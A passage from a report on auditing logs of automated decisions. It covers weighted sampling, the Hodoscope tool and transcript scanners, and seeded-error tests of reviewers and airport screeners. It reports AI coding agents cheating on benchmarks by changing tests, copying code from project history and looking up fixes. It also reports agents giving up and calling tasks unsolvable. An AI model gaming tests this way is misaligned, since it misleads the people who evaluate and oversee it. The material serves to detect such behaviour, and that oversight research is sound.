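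Bad decisions can also cluster. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in the public sessions Transluce examined. A random sample can still represent the log it came from, but it is unreliable for predicting next month's log if a few users account for most of the bad decisions and those users change.

### Weighting the sample by risk

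If software can estimate which decisions are risky, the auditor can read more of those. The sample will then contain too many bad decisions, but the auditor can correct for this if every decision had a known chance of selection above zero. With π as that chance,

estimated number of bad decisions = sum of 1/π over the bad decisions found

Suppose 500 of 50,000 decisions are bad, and a risk score puts 300 of them in a high-risk group of 1,000. The auditor reads 500 decisions from that group and 500 from the other 49,000, and we assume for now that they recognize every bad decision they read. The chance of selection is 1 in 2 in the high-risk group and 1 in 98 in the rest. The auditor finds about 150 bad decisions in the first group and two in the second. Without weighting, the error rate would be estimated at about 15%. Weighting each bad decision by the inverse of its chance of selection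 gives an estimate of 150 × 2 + 2 × 98 = 496 bad decisions, or about 1% of the total.

The estimate is right on average even if the risk scores are poor, though poor scores make it less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the scores only divide the decisions into groups, and that the estimate is valid because the auditor samples at random within each group and weights the results.

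*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this method to estimate each day how often people on an online platform see content that breaks its rules. According to the paper, favouring high-risk items too strongly can make the estimate less stable. In the example above, each find in the larger group adds 98 to the total, so finding three instead of two would raise the estimate by a fifth.

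Finding bad decisions and counting them are therefore best done with different samples. The table compares three ways to read 1,000 decisions. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true number of bad decisions, 500.

| Sample | High-risk decisions read | Others read | Bad decisions found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 20 | 980 | 10 | 156 |
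| Half from each group | 500 | 500 | 152 | 140 |
| Best for the estimate | 128 | 872 | 42 | 112 |

Taking half from each group finds fifteen times as many bad decisions as simple random sampling but barely improves the estimate, because most of the uncertainty is about the 49,000 decisions with low scores. The last row follows a rule from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which makes the chance of reading a decision proportional to

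importance × √(q × (1 − q) ÷ reading cost)

where q is the estimated chance that the decision is bad. Here q is 30% in the high-risk group and 0.4% in the rest, so a high-risk decision should be about seven times as likely to be in the sample. A decision that takes four times as long to read should have half the chance. If a decision is almost certainly bad, the rule gives it a low chance, because reading it would add little to the estimate. Someone who wants to reverse bad decisions should read it first.

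All of this works only if the risk model is not badly wrong about a whole group. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) guards against such an error by choosing a fixed share of the sample without regard to predicted risk, so that no group goes entirely unread. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) groups texts by how three language models classified them, then samples within each group. It also includes the texts of the 71 largest research grants and commitments, where a mistake would most affect the total.

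The weights correct for how the auditor chose the decisions, but not for errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches half of the errors in each group, the estimate would be about 250, and dividing by the hit rate would restore it to 500. If the hit rate differs between groups, the auditor needs a separate rate for each. Mixing the groups in one queue and hiding the scores should help, because a reviewer who knows a decision has a low score may read it less carefully.

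### Hodoscope

A risk score reflects the problems its designers had in mind. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe a program that looks for unfamiliar problems by comparing groups of runs, such as several AI models attempting the same tasks. They argue that misbehaviour is usually more common in some groups than in others, so a reviewer should start with what distinguishes one group from the rest.

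The program splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of files and projects. Two agents that search for a function in different programs therefore get nearly the same summary. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The program uses the embeddings to place the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

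Next, it estimates how densely each group's actions occupy every part of the map. If f_g(x) is the density of group g at point x and there are K groups, the density difference is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (sum of the other groups' densities at x) ÷ (K − 1)

Suppose agent A has a density of 0.30 in the part of the map where agents look through a project's history, and agents B and C have densities of 0.02 and 0.04. The difference between A and the average of the other two is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. In the part where agents run tests, the densities for A, B and C are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.54, so the difference is 0.50 − 0.51 = −0.01. A reviewer examining agent A should look at the history searches first.

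The reviewer can explore the map or follow a suggested reading order. The first action on the list is the one with the greatest density difference. Each later choice has the highest value of

weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

where the weight runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the density difference. An action with a weight of 0.9 that is 0.2 away from one already chosen scores 0.18. An action with a weight of 0.4 that is 1.0 away scores 0.40, so it comes next. This stops the reviewer from reading twenty versions of the same thing.

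The researchers used three sets of coding tasks totaling more than 63,000 actions. For each set, they measured how soon a reviewer guided by the program would reach a known kind of cheating in one target group.

| Test set | Target group | Compared with | Cheating | Share of the target group's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14 other models | Copying code from the project's history | 17.3% of 940 |
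| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | GPT-5 on the original tasks | Changing the tests | 1.1% of 26,375 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 | Four other models | Looking up the fix in the project's history | 3.3% of 4,006 |

Of the three kinds of cheating, only the Commit0 problem was a new discovery. Agents were supposed to rewrite code that the test's designers had removed, but the original was still in the project's history. After the maintainers deleted the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points.

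The next table shows the average position of the first confirmed case in the reading order. The researchers repeated each test ten times on random halves of the data and removed parts of the program to see which mattered.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
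| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. Its central idea, comparing groups, clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest. In the other two sets, starting with the densest parts of the target group's own map worked almost as well. Spreading the reading evenly across the map, without density weighting, was worse than reading at random. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, perhaps because without them the program grouped actions by project instead of by purpose.

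If a fraction p of decisions is bad, a reviewer reading at random has to read about 1/p decisions on average to find the first bad one. These behaviours were common enough that this took fewer than 100. At a base rate of one in a thousand, it would take about 1,000, so a good ranking could save much more reading. But Zhong and colleagues warn that very rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster, and they did not test a base rate that low.

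The results also depend on the reviewer starting with the right group and recognising the cheating at once. With 15 models to compare, a reviewer might have to work through several lists before reaching the relevant one. The researchers identified cheating with fixed rules, such as whether an action changed a test file, so the positions in the table don't account for cheating that a human reviewer could overlook. In their own searches, they found each problem in less than ten minutes and opened at most 12 actions.

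Hodoscope is most likely to miss behaviour that is equally common in every group. If agents A, B and C all had a density of 0.30 for looking through the project's history, the difference would be zero and the program would give those actions little priority. A company that compares this month's refund decisions with last month's could likewise miss a mistake its system has made from the start. Some distinctive behaviour is harmless, such as a different way of fixing bugs, so a person has to judge what the program finds.

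### Searching for a named behaviour

Other tools start with a description of the behaviour to look for. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, which runs scanners over thousands of transcripts. A scanner can search for fixed phrases or ask a language model to judge each transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

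*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal scanner that the researchers built after agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking exercises. They first read some transcripts and saw agents declining to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed some clear refusals, so they had a language model sort transcripts into four categories. When they checked 400 samples, the model's label matched the human label 99.0% of the time. The check also showed that some agents had given up and called the task unsolvable. The original definition of a refusal did not clearly cover this, so the researchers expanded it.

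Docent, Transluce's tool, works in a similar way. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a workflow in which a language model applies a rubric (a written description of the behaviour) to each transcript and then groups the results. Docent can also take requests that do not name a behaviour in advance, such as finding the main reasons an agent fails, but a language model still has to recognise what counts as a failure.

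A model reviewing decisions may not recognise a new kind of problem. When the Hodoscope researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history, the model labelled this "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after the researchers described the trick.

They also gave language models six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had helped them find. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, GPT-4.1's hit rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made the stronger model focus on those patterns and miss others, so an auditor should retest a scanner after changing its instructions.

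Reviewers who check only the transcripts a scanner flags can find its false alarms but not its misses, so Dubois and colleagues advise reading some unflagged transcripts too. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to sample 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test set. True violations were so rare that the researchers struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed cases, and their estimates of the scanner's hit rate remained very uncertain.

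### Dividing the review budget

A ranked list gives a misleading picture of how common a problem is. On ImpossibleBench, an average of 1.2 of the first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list (6%) were cheating, compared with 1.1% of all the target group's actions. The auditor cannot correct this with weights, because the program does not give every action a known chance of selection. For the same reason, the limit of 3 ÷ (n × s) does not apply when an auditor reads a ranked list and finds no problems.

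Random sampling provides that limit but can miss a rare problem. An auditor with time for 1,000 decisions could read 800 at random and 200 from a ranked list. If the auditor catches half the problems in the decisions they read, finding nothing in the random part would give an upper limit of 0.75%, instead of 0.6% for a random sample of 1,000. The chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand problem in the random part would fall from 39% to 33%. In return, the 200 ranked decisions might reveal something distinctive that the random sample would probably miss.

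If the ranked search finds a new problem, the auditor can describe it to a scanner and run the scanner over the whole log. The auditor can then estimate how common the problem is by reading random samples of the flagged and unflagged decisions and weighting the results correctly.

The random sample can also catch many of the mistakes that Hodoscope misses because every group makes them. If every group makes the same mistake in 2% of its decisions, a reviewer who catches half of those mistakes is almost certain to find at least one among 800 random decisions. But reviewers may catch a much smaller share when every system makes the mistake, because they may take it for normal practice if they see it everywhere.

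## Measuring whether the reviewers catch errors

An auditor has to know what share of errors reviewers catch (their hit rate) to estimate how many errors remain in a log. Organisations more often record how many decisions reviewers approve, how long they take and how confident they feel, none of which shows whether they catch errors.

Approval rates don't show whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 decisions, 30 of them bad, and each rejects 30. If the first rejects all the bad decisions and the second rejects 30 good ones, both have an approval rate of 97%, but their hit rates are 100% and zero. Review time is also a poor guide. A very short review suggests that nobody read the case, but a long one doesn't show that the reviewer looked in the right place. Reviewers' confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did with the checklist display that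 Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether a human approval step works until the team that uses it has tested it.

The most direct test is for the organisation to seed known errors among real cases, without telling reviewers which they are, and count how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, point out that US regulators already require such tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

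Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same. Companies have let outsiders test their automatic monitors with seeded failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, staff read about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that the monitors flag, and the company has not extensively evaluated this step. The Claude Code experiment with 1,053 testers used a seeded error, but it tested them as users.

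What the test measures depends on where the planted errors enter the process. Suppose a company plants 100 flawed code changes among everything its agents do. The monitor sends 60 of them to a reviewer, who catches 18. The reviewer's hit rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%, but the whole process catches only 18%. If the company put the flawed changes directly in the reviewer's queue, it would learn only the reviewer's hit rate. The company must also be able to withdraw any planted error that gets through, or the test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

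### Threat image projection

Many airports have long used seeded errors to test security screeners, with a technology called threat image projection (TIP). The software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other forbidden item into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects an item presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners also get a message when they miss a projected item.

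Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. The odds of catching one were about 1.5 times as high for a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate detection, because screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones.

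A screener's score also has to rest on many projections, because some are much harder to spot than others. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula gives its new reliability:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. By the formula, that requires a test 1.71 times as long, or 159 projections. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 required 324 projections, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The average score had risen so much that it left little room to tell good screeners from very good ones.

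The airport was replacing as few as 10% of the projected images a year, so screeners may have scored higher because they had learned to recognise the images. The higher scores therefore do not prove that screeners had become better at finding real threats. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

TIP at this airport also gave no false-alarm rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags broke a rule, such as the limit on liquids. Without a false-alarm rate, a screener who has become better at spotting weapons looks the same as one who has merely become more suspicious. Some systems solve this by showing complete images of bags, including bags known to be safe.

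Screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe when the feedback shows that it contained no projection, although this means the suspicious item could be real. Buser and colleagues therefore argue that airports still need covert tests.

### How seeds change the reviewer

People miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common, so adding seeded errors can raise the hit rate they are meant to measure. The ideal reviewer described earlier, who has a d′ of 2 and weighs misses and false alarms equally, catches about 10% of bad decisions when there are 10 among 1,000. Adding 30 seeded errors raises the base rate from 1% to 3.9%. If the reviewer adjusts to this, the hit rate rises to 27% and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 0.46%. An organisation that seeded errors for a month and then stopped would measure a hit rate of 27%, but its reviewers would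 later drift back towards 10%.

Researchers have tried to use this effect to improve detection. In a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people screened simulated luggage in which only 2% of bags contained a target. The researchers interrupted the screening with bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback only during the bursts. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people were then no more likely to miss a rare target than a common one. But they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

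In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had professional screeners search five sets of bags. Forbidden items were common only in the fourth set. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better in that set and kept some of this advantage in the fifth. Chen and Howe note that sensitivity improved in this study and in a similar one on cervical cancer screening. However, the benefit of seeing many targets in a short period can wear off within a few dozen cases.

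Planted test cases can work as well when they are scattered through the task as when they are grouped together. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection of the other Ts, whether they came in one block or at random intervals. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

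The benefit did not extend to a different kind of target. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the 67 whose seeds contained only one of the two letters became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because seeds drew people's eyes towards items that resembled the seeded target, but did not make them inspect more of the display. An organisation that seeds only refunds for the wrong amount may therefore catch more wrong amounts but no more refunds that go to the wrong person.

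A fourth experiment suggested that seeds work mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every case has the opposite effect, because it reminds people how rare targets are. Feedback given only during bursts leads people to expect more targets.

### Twelve seeds out of forty

Suppose a company places 40 seeded errors among its refund decisions and reviewers catch 12 of them. The estimated hit rate, p, is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. With so few seeds, chance could easily have made the result higher or lower. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of hit rates that fit the result:

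(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 18% to 45%. If reviewers caught 120 of 400 seeds, it would narrow to between 26% and 35%.

Now suppose the same reviewers read 10,000 real decisions and found 60 errors. Dividing 60 by the hit rate gives the estimated total.

| Hit rate | Estimated errors | Estimated errors missed |
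|---|---|---|
| 100% (every error caught) | 60 | 0 |
| 45% | 133 | 73 |
| 30% | 200 | 140 |
| 18% | 333 | 273 |

Without the test, the company might report that 0.6% of its refund decisions were wrong. The test results raise the best estimate to 2%, with a plausible range of 1.3% to 3.3%. The range should be somewhat wider, because chance also affected how many real errors the reviewers found.

The test also matters if reviewers find no errors. If they find none in 1,000 random decisions, the upper limit on the error rate, calculated with the formula given earlier, is 1% at a hit rate of 30%, and 1.7% if a cautious auditor uses a hit rate of 18%.

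### Seeds unlike the real errors

These estimates assume that reviewers catch seeds and real errors equally often. If they catch real errors only half as often as seeds, their hit rate for real errors is 15%, and the 60 they found imply a total of 400, well outside the range in the table. Using more seeds would narrow the interval around the wrong number without revealing the problem.

Seeds can be recognisable, and some airport screeners report spotting projections because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how this affects detection by having 83 screeners search images from a large airport. About one projection in six had a visible flaw. Detection was not clearly different when the threat passed through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, but the threat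 was easier to find when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it.

Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that removing the badly aligned projections would raise the airport's miss rate on projected items only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Flaws were much rarer when threats were projected into bags (7%) than among loose items in a tray (45%), so an airport could avoid many of them by choosing where to project the threats. Written seeds can have similar flaws. A reviewer might recognize a fake claim by its round number or unusual case ID, without examining the decision.

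A test with planted errors can also leave out the hardest kinds of error. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If the test had left out those seven, the best system would have scored 76% instead of 71% without being any better at reviewing. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

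Errors that customers' appeals or later audits have exposed make good seeds because they really happened. But they leave out errors that nobody has found, which may be harder to spot. Pistillo and colleagues add that people who suspect a test may behave differently, so seeded tests probably overstate detection in ordinary work. A low score on easy seeds is therefore more informative than a high one. The testers who missed most of the clearly dangerous commands in Claude Code would probably have missed even more of the subtle ones.

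### Adding a second reviewer

An organisation whose reviewers miss many errors could have two people check each decision. If each person misses half of the errors, and their misses are independent, 25% of the errors (0.5 × 0.5) will get past both. But the misses are rarely independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. The table shows three invented cases in which each reviewer misses half of the errors.

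| Errors | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard, with independent misses | 50% | 25% |
| Half easy (20% missed) and half hard (80% missed) | 50% | 34% |
| Half obvious and half absent from the file that both reviewers read | 50% | 50% |

In the last case the second reviewer adds nothing, because both reviewers catch every obvious error and neither can find the remaining errors without more information. A third reviewer won't help either if all three read the same report from an agent and it leaves out the mistake.

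Laboratory evidence on double review is mixed. In the 2007 luggage research, as Chen and Howe describe it, pairs of searchers missed no fewer targets than the better searcher did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Errors in visual search* suggests one reason the results might differ. Misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them, but people were more likely to miss the same faint targets repeatedly.

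Combining reviewers may help more when they work differently. Litvak's AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a combined list of every system's objections would include the mistaken ones too.

The gain also depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they differ. If each of the first two independently catches half of the cancers, both catch the same 25% and only one catches another 50%. If the third radiologist confirms 80% of those, the process catches 65% of cancers, instead of the 75% that at least one of the first two caught. Recalling every patient whom either of the first two flagged would catch all 75%, but cause more false alarms.

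A second reviewer may also make the first less careful, because each leaves the work to the other. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and under the checking rule it could be sensible. In the earlier example, a one-minute check saved 1.2 minutes on average. If a colleague will find 60% of the errors anyway, the first reviewer's check saves only 0.48 minutes, less than the minute it takes. The rule therefore predicts less careful checking, but this is not an experimental finding. An organisation could test it by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch when they know they are alone and when they know a colleague will also check.

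Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better used on seeds, which are added images that always contain a target. In one condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add seeds. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the seeds and got feedback on them. A reviewer checked anything they flagged in the real images.

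In the first experiment, which used letters, people with the seeded images took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. In the second, which used blurred discs resembling tumours, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence of better sensitivity, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. The study could not show which method is better, because only 13 or 14 people searched the images in each condition and none of them were radiologists.

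### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

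Article 14 does not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system that enters use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must also have competent people oversee them.

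The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22, as adopted, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful, so a company cannot avoid the rule by having someone sign the decision without considering it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

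None of these provisions sets a minimum hit rate or requires a test with seeded errors. The biometric rule sets how many people must check a match, but not how many false matches they must catch. Two officers could follow the rule, compare the same two blurred photographs, and make the same mistake.

Rules for reviewing automated decisions may assume abilities that people don't have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them.

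EU aviation law goes further and requires additional training for airport screeners whose TIP scores fall below a certain threshold, according to Buser and colleagues. Screeners are therefore held to a measured detection rate, though only for projected images, which are easier to find than real weapons.
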